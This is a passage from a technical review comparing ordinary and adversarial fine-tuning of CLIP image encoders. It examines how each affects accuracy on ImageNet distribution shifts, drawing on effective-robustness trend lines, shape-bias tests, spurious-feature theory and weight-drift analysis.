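The small gain on ImageNet-Sketch from ordinary fine-tuning is doubtful. Chopra and colleagues report the same figure, 43.34%, for the ordinarily fine-tuned model and for a model that averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which suggests a copying error. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* gives 39.1% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP model, averaged over three training runs, which would be a loss of about 2 points. The same paper gives 56.8% on ImageNet-R, so the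 loss there may be closer to 12 points than 8.

### How much of the loss follows from lower ImageNet accuracy

The adversarial methods also became less accurate on ImageNet, so their drops in shifted accuracy are upper bounds on the loss of effective robustness. For ordinary fine-tuning, the drop is a lower bound. On ImageNet-R, ordinary fine-tuning lost at least 8 points of effective robustness and TeCoA lost at most 24, so these bounds alone don't show which lost more.

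Trend lines give rough estimates. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the lines used in the previous section apply here too. For ImageNet-V2, two points are enough to draw one:

- At 88.3% ImageNet accuracy, Taori and colleagues expect an ordinary classifier to lose 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2.
- At 76.1%, ResNet-50 lies 0.8 points below their line. Its score of 62.7%, as measured by Wang, Jia and colleagues, puts the line at about 63.5%.

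Each cell below gives the change in accuracy relative to zero-shot CLIP, then the estimated change in effective robustness, both in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +7.3 / −5 | +1.9 / −4 | −8.0 / −17 |
| TeCoA | −15.4 / −5 | −15.6 / −12 | −24.3 / −18 |
| FARE | −17.5 / −3 | −12.8 / −7 | −21.0 / −13 |
| PMG-AFT | −13.0 / −8 | −10.3 / −8 | −18.5 / −16 |
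| LAAT | −14.2 / −7 | −11.3 / −8 | −19.9 / −15 |

On ImageNet-R, lower ImageNet accuracy explains only 3 to 8 points of each adversarial method's drop. But ordinary fine-tuning lost about as much effective robustness as the adversarial methods did. Its ImageNet accuracy rose by 11.5 points, which should have raised its ImageNet-R accuracy by 9 points. Instead, its ImageNet-R accuracy fell by 8, a loss of about 17 points of effective robustness. The three-run average gives a lower ImageNet-R score for ordinary fine-tuning. Using that score and assuming similar ImageNet accuracy, the loss would be about 21 points, more than for any adversarial method.

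On ImageNet-V2, lower ImageNet accuracy explains 40% to 85% of the adversarial methods' drops. CLIP started only about 7 points above that line, and every method except FARE ended within about 2 points of it. On ImageNet-Sketch, the adversarial methods seem to have lost more effective robustness than ordinary fine-tuning, but this depends on the doubtful figure. Replacing that figure with 39.1% raises the loss from ordinary fine-tuning to about 8 points, the same as for PMG-AFT and LAAT.

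ImageNet-A is the only test set on which adversarial fine-tuning clearly did more harm than ordinary fine-tuning by both measures. All the models compared have ImageNet accuracy below ResNet-50's 76.1%, a range in which ordinary classifiers score close to chance on ImageNet-A, so the change in ImageNet accuracy explains almost none of the drops in ImageNet-A accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning kept about two thirds of CLIP's effective robustness on this set, LAAT just over a third, and TeCoA about 15%.

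The fitted lines are uncertain at such low accuracies because TeCoA, FARE and LAAT all score below AlexNet, the weakest standard model used in the fit. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s listed by Taori and colleagues provide a check for ImageNet-V2. One has 47.9% ImageNet accuracy and lies only 1.4 points above their line, and the other has 44.3% and lies 0.2 points above it. This report has no such check for ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

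### The same comparison with ViT-B/16

In an appendix, Chopra and colleagues repeat the comparison with the more accurate ViT-B/16. The first row gives zero-shot CLIP's accuracy, and the other rows give changes from it in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.35% | 61.90% | 48.30% | 77.60% | 50.10% |
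| Ordinary fine-tuning | +13.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 | −12.0 | −13.5 |
| TeCoA | −1.6 | −9.6 | −16.2 | −20.4 | −41.6 |
| FARE | −10.2 | −12.1 | −12.9 | −18.3 | −40.9 |
| PMG-AFT | +0.2 | −7.1 | −9.9 | −16.4 | −37.8 |
| LAAT | −4.2 | −10.4 | −11.5 | −18.7 | −32.3 |

PMG-AFT's ImageNet accuracy is almost identical to CLIP's, so its accuracy drops on the four shifted sets are direct estimates of lost effective robustness. Low ImageNet accuracy therefore can't be the main reason adversarially fine-tuned models do badly on these sets.

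Based on the same lines as before, ordinary fine-tuning lost an estimated 24 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, 12 on ImageNet-Sketch and 7 on ImageNet-V2, compared with 16, 10 and 7 for PMG-AFT. Ordinary fine-tuning left the model more accurate on all three sets, but closer to the trend for ordinary ImageNet classifiers on the first two. This comparison doesn't work on ImageNet-A, because the ordinarily fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy of 81% is past the bend in the trend, where ordinary classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-A rises rapidly.

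Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, as it did in the earlier studies of CLIP. This is another reason to doubt the gain reported for ViT-B/32.

### How reliable the baselines are

Chopra and colleagues introduced GRACE, their own fine-tuning method, in this paper, and all the models above are baselines for it. Researchers have less reason to tune a competing method carefully than their own, and results for these methods vary with who trained them. Wang and colleagues, who proposed PMG-AFT, fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and found that PMG-AFT's average clean accuracy was comparable to the original CLIP's and slightly higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Later researchers who retrained PMG-AFT on the same dataset found large drops in accuracy on ImageNet.

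The ordinary baseline may also be weaker than it could be. It reached 74.9% on ImageNet, while the fine-tuned ViT-B/32 that Crabbé and colleagues measured reached 78%.

Some results in the appendix may not come from training under the shared schedule. The ViT-B/16 row for FLYP, which fine-tunes with CLIP's own contrastive loss, matches the scores that Goyal and colleagues published in 2022 on all five test sets, to every published digit. Copying published scores is common, but a copied row doesn't compare methods under the same training conditions. In the appendix, ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet also raised ViT-B/16's average accuracy on eight unrelated datasets, including cars, flowers and satellite images, from 64.9% to 71.5%, but lowered ViT-B/32's average on the same datasets from 59.3% to 57.2%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

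The main table gives one figure per model and test set, with no error bars. Random variation between runs is probably small for ordinary fine-tuning, since *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* reports standard deviations over three runs of at most about 0.3 points on the shifted sets. It could be larger for adversarial fine-tuning but is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 points or more.

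ObjectNet is missing from the comparison. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* gives an ObjectNet accuracy of 39.6% for the ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-B/32, about 4 points below the 43.6% that Wang, Jia and colleagues measured for zero-shot CLIP. PMG-AFT lost 11.8 points in the study by Xing and colleagues. Xing and colleagues seem to have used all 313 ObjectNet classes, so the two losses are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary fine-tuning does less damage than adversarial fine-tuning on ObjectNet too.

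### Why PMG-AFT lost so much more at 4/255

PMG-AFT reduced clean accuracy much less when Xing and colleagues used it to train the same CLIP model at 1/255. The table gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from each study's own zero-shot CLIP.

| Test set | PMG-AFT at 1/255 | PMG-AFT at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +2.0 | −5.2 |
| ImageNet-R | −5.2 | −18.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.6 | −10.3 |
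| ImageNet-A | −17.4 | −24.5 |

Other methods show the same pattern on datasets unrelated to ImageNet. On car models, FARE lost 3.5 points in the study at 1/255 and 17.6 in the study at 4/255, while TeCoA lost 18.0 and 40.8.

Perturbation size is the obvious explanation. A training attack of 4/255 is large for this model. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains ViT-B/32 in two settings from earlier work, with 2-step attacks at 1/255 and 10-step attacks at 2/255. The cleanest evidence comes from Schlarmann and colleagues, who trained ViT-L/14 at 2/255 and 4/255 and changed nothing else. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was lower at 4/255 by 5.8 points for TeCoA and 5.3 for FARE. If each doubling lowered accuracy by that much, going from 1/255 to 4/255 would lower it by about 11 points, which is most of the 13-point difference between PMG-AFT's two accuracy losses on ImageNet-R.

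That calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the smaller model and a different loss respond in the same way. Chopra and colleagues varied perturbation size only for GRACE, whose average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R fell by 0.8 points as the perturbation size rose from 1/255 to 4/255. GRACE freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, so it may limit the damage at any perturbation size.

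Perturbation size also can't explain why two studies disagree at 4/255. TeCoA and FARE lost 13.6 and 7.7 points on ImageNet-R in Schlarmann and colleagues' study, but 24.3 and 21.0 in Chopra and colleagues' study. Schlarmann and colleagues used a larger model, which may tolerate attacks better, and trained for two epochs. Chopra and colleagues list 50 epochs, and the shared schedule implies that this applies to the baselines too. If so, their encoders saw 25 times as many attacked images. Longer training is a plausible cause, because Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness declines late in ordinary fine-tuning, but none of these studies varied training length for an adversarial method.

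Training length may also have contributed to the gap between the two PMG-AFT models, but Xing and colleagues don't report how many epochs they trained for. They also used half the learning rate, and 2-step attacks instead of 10-step ones.

Differences in prompts explain less of the gap between the two studies. Xing and colleagues used one sentence per test set, while Chopra and colleagues used the standard ImageNet prompt set. This probably accounts for much of the 3.7-point difference between their zero-shot scores on ImageNet-R, and a higher starting score makes the drop look larger. But better prompts should help the fine-tuned model too, so they can't explain why PMG-AFT scored 59.9% in the first study and only 50.3% in the second.

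### Ordinary fine-tuning compared with milder adversarial training

Milder adversarial training does less damage, so it may do no more harm than ordinary fine-tuning. For ViT-L/14, the two can be compared only across studies. Wortsman and colleagues, who used the version of the model that takes larger images, found that ordinary end-to-end fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet-R and 3.0 on ImageNet-Sketch. Of the four encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues trained, only TeCoA⁴ lost more than that on both sets. FARE² lost far less, although it did not get the gain of nearly 10 points on ImageNet that ordinary fine-tuning brings. TeCoA² and FARE⁴ lost less than the ordinarily fine-tuned model by margins of under 2 points, which are too small to trust across studies.

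The result for ViT-B/32 is similar on renditions but not on unusual photographs. At 1/255, PMG-AFT lost 5.2 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 8 to 12 for ordinary fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, it lost 17.4 points, compared with about 10 for ordinary fine-tuning. None of these studies reports ImageNet-A results for FARE at 1/255 or 2/255, so it is unclear whether any adversarial method can match ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-A.

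## Why can adversarial training help ImageNet classifiers on sketches but hurt CLIP?

Adversarial training makes some ImageNet classifiers better at recognising sketches and renditions, while adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP worse at it. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of model start with different knowledge. A classifier trained only on ImageNet has seen few drawings, so it has little ability to recognise them in the first place, and training on adversarial images seems to make it rely more on shape, which drawings preserve. CLIP has already learned to recognise drawings from web data and can lose that ability during fine-tuning. This explanation is an inference from separate studies rather than an experimental result, and it doesn't account for CLIP's lower accuracy on photographs after fine-tuning.

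### Gains on renditions without any web data

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest example in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*. They trained two ViT-B/16 classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, one on ordinary images and one on images attacked at 4/255. Adversarial training ran for 300 epochs with strong data augmentation. The last column of the table shows the estimated change in effective robustness, based on the same trend lines as the earlier comparisons of CLIP models.

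| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change | Change in effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.6% | 76.9% | −5.8 | |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.4% | 64.8% | −6.6 | +1 |
| ImageNet-R | 47.9% | 55.8% | +7.8 | +14 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.4% | 40.1% | +5.7 | +11 |
| ImageNet-A | 28.0% | 12.4% | −15.7 | |

The adversarially trained classifier is less accurate on ImageNet but more accurate on renditions and sketches, so its relative and effective robustness both improve there. Its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 drops about as much as the trend predicts from its lower ImageNet accuracy.

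The large drop on ImageNet-A may also result from lower ImageNet accuracy. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, the trend for ImageNet-A is so steep that a loss of 2 points on the 200 shared classes would explain the whole drop. This doesn't explain CLIP's drop, because its accuracy on ImageNet-A fell sharply even when its ImageNet accuracy stayed the same.

Taori and colleagues had already reported gains of this kind in an appendix on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where several adversarially trained models have positive effective and relative robustness on both datasets. On ImageNet-R, the best of these models has 22.7 points of effective robustness and is 5.7 points more accurate than its baseline. It also contains denoising blocks, extra layers that smooth the network's internal signals, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain.

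Adversarial training can improve accuracy on renditions without lowering ImageNet accuracy. AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images together, with separate normalisation layers for each. In experiments by Croce and colleagues, it raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy to 53.0% on ImageNet-R and 39.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, and slightly increased ImageNet accuracy, to 83.4%.

### Evidence from larger collections of models

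These gains are not a general rule, because resistance to attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to natural shifts. Across the models that Taori and colleagues collected, excluding the standard ones used to fit the trend, effective robustness on ImageNet-R correlated only weakly with resistance to attacks ($r = 0.30$). The correlation was slightly negative for ObjectNet ($r = -0.19$) and ImageNet-A ($r = -0.12$), and almost zero for ImageNet-V2.

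*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models, reports an inherent trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. The ViT-B/16 results above fit that claim on ImageNet-A but contradict it on renditions and sketches, so a single score for natural robustness can hide opposite effects on different datasets.

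*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the largest collection of adversarially trained models. Of its 706 models, 56 are ImageNet classifiers trained against attacks of 4/255. The researchers tested these 56 on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and 15 kinds of image corruption, but not on ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on most of the shifted sets rose linearly with ImageNet accuracy, though the relationship was weak for ImageNet-A.

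Adversarially trained classifiers thus follow their own trends. But Li and colleagues fitted these trends only to adversarially trained models, so the trends don't show whether adversarial training makes a model do better or worse under shift than ordinary classifiers. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can also differ under shift. An adversarially trained ViT-B and a small convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, both score about 73% on ImageNet, but the ViT-B averages 42.4% under shift and the ConvNeXt-T 38.2%.

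The benchmark mainly measures robust accuracy, which fell by an average of 27 points when the ImageNet models were attacked on shifted images instead of ImageNet images. The robust accuracy of the top-ranked model, a large vision transformer called Swin-L, fell from 59.8% to 23.6%, and its clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 45.8%. Robust accuracy was 76% of clean accuracy on ImageNet but only 51% under shift, so attacks succeeded more often even on images the model classified correctly without an attack.

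The CLIP encoder TeCoA⁴ did not show this decline on renditions or sketches. Under attacks of the same size, its robust accuracy was between 56% and 63% of its clean accuracy on each of ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The comparison with Swin-L is only approximate because Swin-L's average includes corrupted images and the harder photographs of ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

Li and colleagues also extrapolated their trend and predicted that a model with perfect robust accuracy on ImageNet would reach only 43% under shift. Such a model is far beyond any that exists, but the prediction suggests that better defences on ImageNet alone won't solve the problem.

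### From texture to shape

A common explanation for the gains on sketches is that adversarial training makes classifiers rely on shape instead of texture. Sketches keep an object's outline but lose most of its texture, so they give little information to a classifier that recognises cats mainly by their fur.

The usual test of shape bias uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A model's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found that average shape bias was about 25% for ordinary versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and 67% for adversarially trained versions. In the ViT-B/16 pair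 of Croce and colleagues, accuracy on cue-conflict images rose from 30.5% to 59.5%.

Chen and colleagues also removed each cue in turn, using only images that both versions of a network had classified correctly. The results for ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Alteration | Main cue removed | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut into patches and shuffled | Shape | 58.0% | 34.5% |
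| Repainted in a random style | Texture | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Reduced to pure black and white | Texture | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Reduced to a silhouette | Texture | 4.0% | 22.3% |

The adversarially trained network did worse when images lost their shape and better when they lost their texture. The test used only images that both versions recognise, which favours the adversarially trained network because it is 18 points less accurate on ImageNet overall. This bias is unlikely to explain a threefold difference on black-and-white images. The pattern also held for the other two architectures, except that adversarial training made GoogLeNet slightly worse on repainted images.

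Changes in the filters, the small pattern detectors inside these networks, may explain part of the shift. After adversarial training, the filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet were much smoother on average. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the images, AlexNet's smoother first layer blocked most of it, while the ordinary AlexNet's first layer let it through. A filter that doesn't respond to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels is harder to attack, and it probably also discards fine texture. Smoother filters can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50's shape bias rose the most even though its filters did not become smoother on average.

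*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) disputes that adversarial training increases the use of shape at all. One objection is that shape bias is a ratio, so a model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. A model can therefore raise its score just by getting worse at recognising texture. The paper also reports that people often can't recognise the texture in cue-conflict images, and sometimes can't recognise the shape.

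They built a replacement test with 6,000 images in 20 categories, half of which people recognise mainly by shape and half mainly by texture. Each image contains only one of these cues, and the score depends on how high the correct class ranks among all the model's classes. On the old test, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s had a much stronger shape preference than an ordinary one ($p = 0.00005$). On the new test, the difference was not significant ($p = 0.49$), and adversarial training did not increase the use of either cue.

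The black-and-white and silhouette results are plain accuracies, so the objection to ratios doesn't apply to them, or to the gains on ImageNet-Sketch. Adversarial training clearly helps with some images that lack texture, but it's less clear that "shape" is the right name for what the models learn. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), an adversarially trained model was still well below the human range of shape bias. Like an ordinary model, it also grouped images mainly by the scene around the object rather than by the object's general shape.

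### What CLIP has to lose

ImageNet contains hardly any renditions, so an ImageNet classifier has almost no specialised ability to recognise them before adversarial training. Any shift towards features that survive in a drawing therefore improves its performance on them. CLIP recognises renditions well largely because its web data includes drawings and paintings, and fine-tuning on ImageNet's photographs does little to preserve that ability. Adversarial training could shift CLIP's features in the same way, but the benefit would be small compared with the loss of that ability.

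If this account is right, the two kinds of model should become more alike. The next table compares the ViT-B/16 classifiers of Croce and colleagues with the CLIP ViT-B/16 that Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned with PMG-AFT. Both groups trained against attacks of 4/255.

| Test set | ImageNet only, ordinary | ImageNet only, adversarial | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP after PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83% | 77% | 68% | 69% |
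| ImageNet-V2 | 71% | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| ImageNet-R | 48% | 56% | 78% | 61% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34% | 40% | 48% | 38% |
| ImageNet-A | 28% | 12% | 50% | 12% |

Zero-shot CLIP was 30 points more accurate than the ordinary classifier on ImageNet-R. After both models were adversarially trained, the gap was 5 points. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP went from 14 points ahead to 2 points behind, and on ImageNet-A its 22-point lead disappeared.

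The convergence is only partial. CLIP is still less accurate on ImageNet, so its effective robustness on ImageNet-R remains higher, at about 32 points compared with 20. The two groups also used different losses, augmentation and training lengths. With a larger model and shorter training, however, TeCoA⁴ still scores 74.3% on ImageNet-R, far above the ImageNet-only classifier.

Ordinary fine-tuning also gives some support to the idea that CLIP forgets. It lowered the same CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 12 points, so fine-tuning can cause a large loss on renditions without adversarial attacks, although attacks made the loss larger.

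CLIP may also have less to gain because it already relies on shape. On their new test, Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in all three CLIP models, which came from the public OpenCLIP project. But adversarial training did not change the preferences of ResNet-50s on that test. On the old test, adversarial training had a large effect, but two of the three CLIP models showed no clear shape preference. Neither test supports both parts of the argument, so the case for forgetting is stronger than the case that CLIP has no room to improve its use of shape.

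One could test this explanation by adversarially fine-tuning the CLIP model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on web photographs with renditions removed. If forgetting is the main cause, this model should lose much less accuracy on sketches than one trained on unfiltered web data, and might even improve.

### Why attacks can push a model towards backgrounds

CLIP's largest losses were on photographs, in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so forgetting renditions can't explain them. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) propose a mechanism that could apply to these losses. They argue that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, which accompany a class in the training data but don't define it. Backgrounds are a typical example, such as the water in many photographs of boats.

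They analyse a linear model in which an input $X$ has core features, which determine the output, and spurious features, which are only correlated with the core ones. The output is

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle + W$$

where $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, $W$ is independent normal noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ is zero on every spurious feature. Ordinary training with unlimited data would recover $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ and ignore the spurious features. Adversarial training instead minimises

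$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2\right]$$

The norm $p$ determines what the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ limits: the sum of the absolute changes for $\ell_1$, their Euclidean length for $\ell_2$, and only the largest single change for $\ell_\infty$.

The attacker can move the prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and will move it in whichever direction increases the error. The worst-case error on one example is therefore

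$$|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q$$

Before the attack, the error $Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle$ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$$

Its average absolute value is $c_1\sigma_\theta$, with $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$. Squaring the worst-case error and averaging gives the closed form

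$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = (1-c_1^2)\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Training now penalizes both the ordinary error $\sigma_\theta$ and the norm $\|\theta\|_q$. Spurious features are useful if they reduce the norm by more than they increase the error.

Suppose that a spurious feature is nearly a copy of a core feature, so a model can divide a total weight of 1 between them with almost no extra error. The benefit depends on the attack:

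| Attack | Norm that training penalises | All weight on the core feature | Weight split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | Euclidean length of the weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, splitting the weight forces the attacker to spread a fixed budget over more features. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so the split doesn't help.

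This result changes when the features differ in scale. If the spurious feature takes values three times as large as the core feature, a weight of 1/3 produces the same output, so using it alone would cut the $\ell_\infty$ penalty from 1 to 0.33. A change large enough to disrupt the core feature is then too small to disrupt the spurious one. Adversarial training therefore encourages the model to use the spurious feature under $\ell_\infty$ attacks as well.

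Moayeri and colleagues checked this reasoning with a model of two core and three spurious features. As the budget grew, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training placed more weight on the spurious features. Under $\ell_\infty$ training, the model did not use the spurious features until the researchers increased the scale of those features. When they then changed the correlations between training and test data, performance fell more for models that could use the spurious features than for models restricted to core features.

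### Twenty ResNets on ObjectNet and altered backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on real images using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They used ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained with five sizes of $\ell_2$ attack and five sizes of $\ell_\infty$ attack, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared the shift in ObjectNet, which breaks the usual link between an object and its surroundings, with the shift in ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the whole picture but keeps the original background.

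All models had roughly the same ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy, but adversarially trained models had a lower ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training harms natural robustness when a shift breaks spurious correlations, even after accounting for these models' lower ImageNet accuracy.

However, the ratio of shifted accuracy to ImageNet accuracy does not fully correct for differences in ImageNet accuracy. On the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted, the ratio is 0.46 for an ordinary classifier with 75% accuracy on ImageNet but 0.39 for one with 60%. A less accurate model would therefore have a lower ratio even if it relied no more on backgrounds. Taori and colleagues took this trend into account and found a slightly negative correlation on ObjectNet, which suggests a smaller effect in the same direction.

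ImageNet-9 tests reliance on backgrounds more directly by changing only the background. It places objects on backgrounds from either the same class or a random class and measures the drop in accuracy between the two. The drop was larger than for ordinarily trained models in nine of the ten models trained with $\ell_2$ attacks, but in only five of the ten trained with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained with large $\ell_2$ attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

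Results are similar on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on backgrounds that usually match the bird in training but often don't in testing. All ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models had a larger gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary models.

### How far this applies to CLIP

Researchers usually fine-tune CLIP with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, for which both the theory and the evidence are weakest. For these attacks, the theory predicts greater reliance on backgrounds only if background features have a larger scale than object features, and nobody knows whether they do in CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues also found that $\ell_\infty$ training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds in wider ResNets, which their theory doesn't explain.

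The theory also describes the best possible solution to a training problem, regardless of where training starts. Fine-tuning starts with an encoder that already works well and may stop long before it reaches that solution. In the theory's model, core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, but in real images a spurious feature can be a property of the object itself, such as its colour.

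Training without labels, as in FARE, wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem. If the background helps to predict the original CLIP's embedding and is harder to disrupt than the object, training still pushes the encoder to use it.

PMG-AFT seems to lower CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet more than ordinary fine-tuning does, which fits this mechanism. But ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so the loss could be unrelated to backgrounds. Testing CLIP on ImageNet-9 before and after adversarial fine-tuning would distinguish these explanations.

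Backgrounds are a poor explanation for CLIP's drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, because objects there should appear in much the same surroundings as in ImageNet.

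## What in the training causes the loss, and which changes reduce it?

Training on attacked images seems to cause most of the loss in robustness, and penalizing changes in the encoder's outputs reduces it. Researchers have proposed four more specific explanations: the weights move too far, the features become distorted, the encoder stops responding to small changes in pixels, or the fine-tuning data and loss function differ too much from those used in CLIP's pre-training. All four have some support, but none explains the whole pattern of losses.

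### Distance from the original weights

The case for weight drift comes from *The Geometry of Robustness*, in which Chopra and colleagues derive a bound on a model's worst expected loss across ImageNet images, naturally shifted images and attacked images. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the fine-tuned ones, the bound is

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) \le \hat{R}_{\text{ID}}(\theta) + \frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2n\sigma^2} + \frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big(\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2_\theta R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)]\big) + \max_{s,t} d(D_s, D_t) + \lambda^*$$

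The first term on the right is the loss on the $n$ training images. The second is the drift, and the trace measures sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. $d$ is the discrepancy between two kinds of image. Of the remaining symbols, $\sigma$ is the width of the random noise that the proof adds to the weights, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $\lambda^*$ is the error of the best single model for all three kinds of image.

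An upper bound can show that a model with little drift is safe, but not that drift causes a loss. The formula also leaves the importance of drift unclear, because the main text divides the squared drift by $n$ and the appendix does not.

Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and computed relative drift, $\|\theta-\theta_0\|/\|\theta_0\|$, for eight methods. Besides those already described, the methods included WiSE-FT, which averages fine-tuned weights with the original ones, and TPGM, which limits how far fine-tuning can move the weights. The last two columns give the change in clean accuracy from zero-shot CLIP, in percentage points.

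| Method | Trains on attacked images | Relative drift | Eight unrelated datasets | ImageNet-V2, Sketch and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Yes | 0.47 | −20.6 | −18.4 |
| FARE | Yes | 0.43 | −14.7 | −17.1 |
| LAAT | Yes | 0.41 | −15.9 | −15.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 0.38 | −2.1 | +0.4 |
| PMG-AFT | Yes | 0.13 | −14.1 | −14.0 |
| TPGM | No | 0.11 | −1.1 | +1.3 |
| GRACE | Yes | 0.09 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
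| WiSE-FT | No | 0.08 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

Chopra and colleagues report a correlation of −0.82 between drift and accuracy on the eight unrelated datasets, but the correlation calculated from their published values is about −0.71. With only eight models, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.94 to almost zero.

Drift doesn't explain the losses of two methods. Ordinary fine-tuning drifted almost as far as LAAT but lost only 2 points on the unrelated datasets, compared with 16 for LAAT. This contradicts the paper's statement that every method with drift above 0.30 lost more than 15%. PMG-AFT drifted about as little as TPGM but lost 14 points. The use of attacked images in training predicts a method's losses better than its drift does, except for GRACE.

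Comparing TeCoA with PMG-AFT is close to a controlled test, because PMG-AFT is TeCoA with two added penalties. The penalties cut drift by 72% but recovered less than a third of TeCoA's loss on the unrelated datasets and about a quarter of its loss on the three ImageNet shifts. Drift may contribute to the loss, but most of the loss remained when drift was low.

One reason may be that total distance counts all weights equally. In an appendix, Chopra and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss varies by more than a factor of ten between CLIP's layers. Changes of equal size to different layers can therefore have very different effects.

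### Restricting which weights can change

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, provides another test. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows, so the weights can change in far fewer directions. The table shows results from Chopra and colleagues with and without such restrictions. The combined average is the mean of two averages, one over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R and the other over the eight unrelated datasets.

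| Method | ImageNet | Combined average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.3% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all weights | 74.9% | 56.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA | 72.8% | 55.0% |
| TeCoA, all weights | 52.5% | 38.0% |
| TeCoA, LoRA | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| PMG-AFT, all weights | 58.2% | 43.4% |
| PMG-AFT, VPT | 70.0% | 52.0% |

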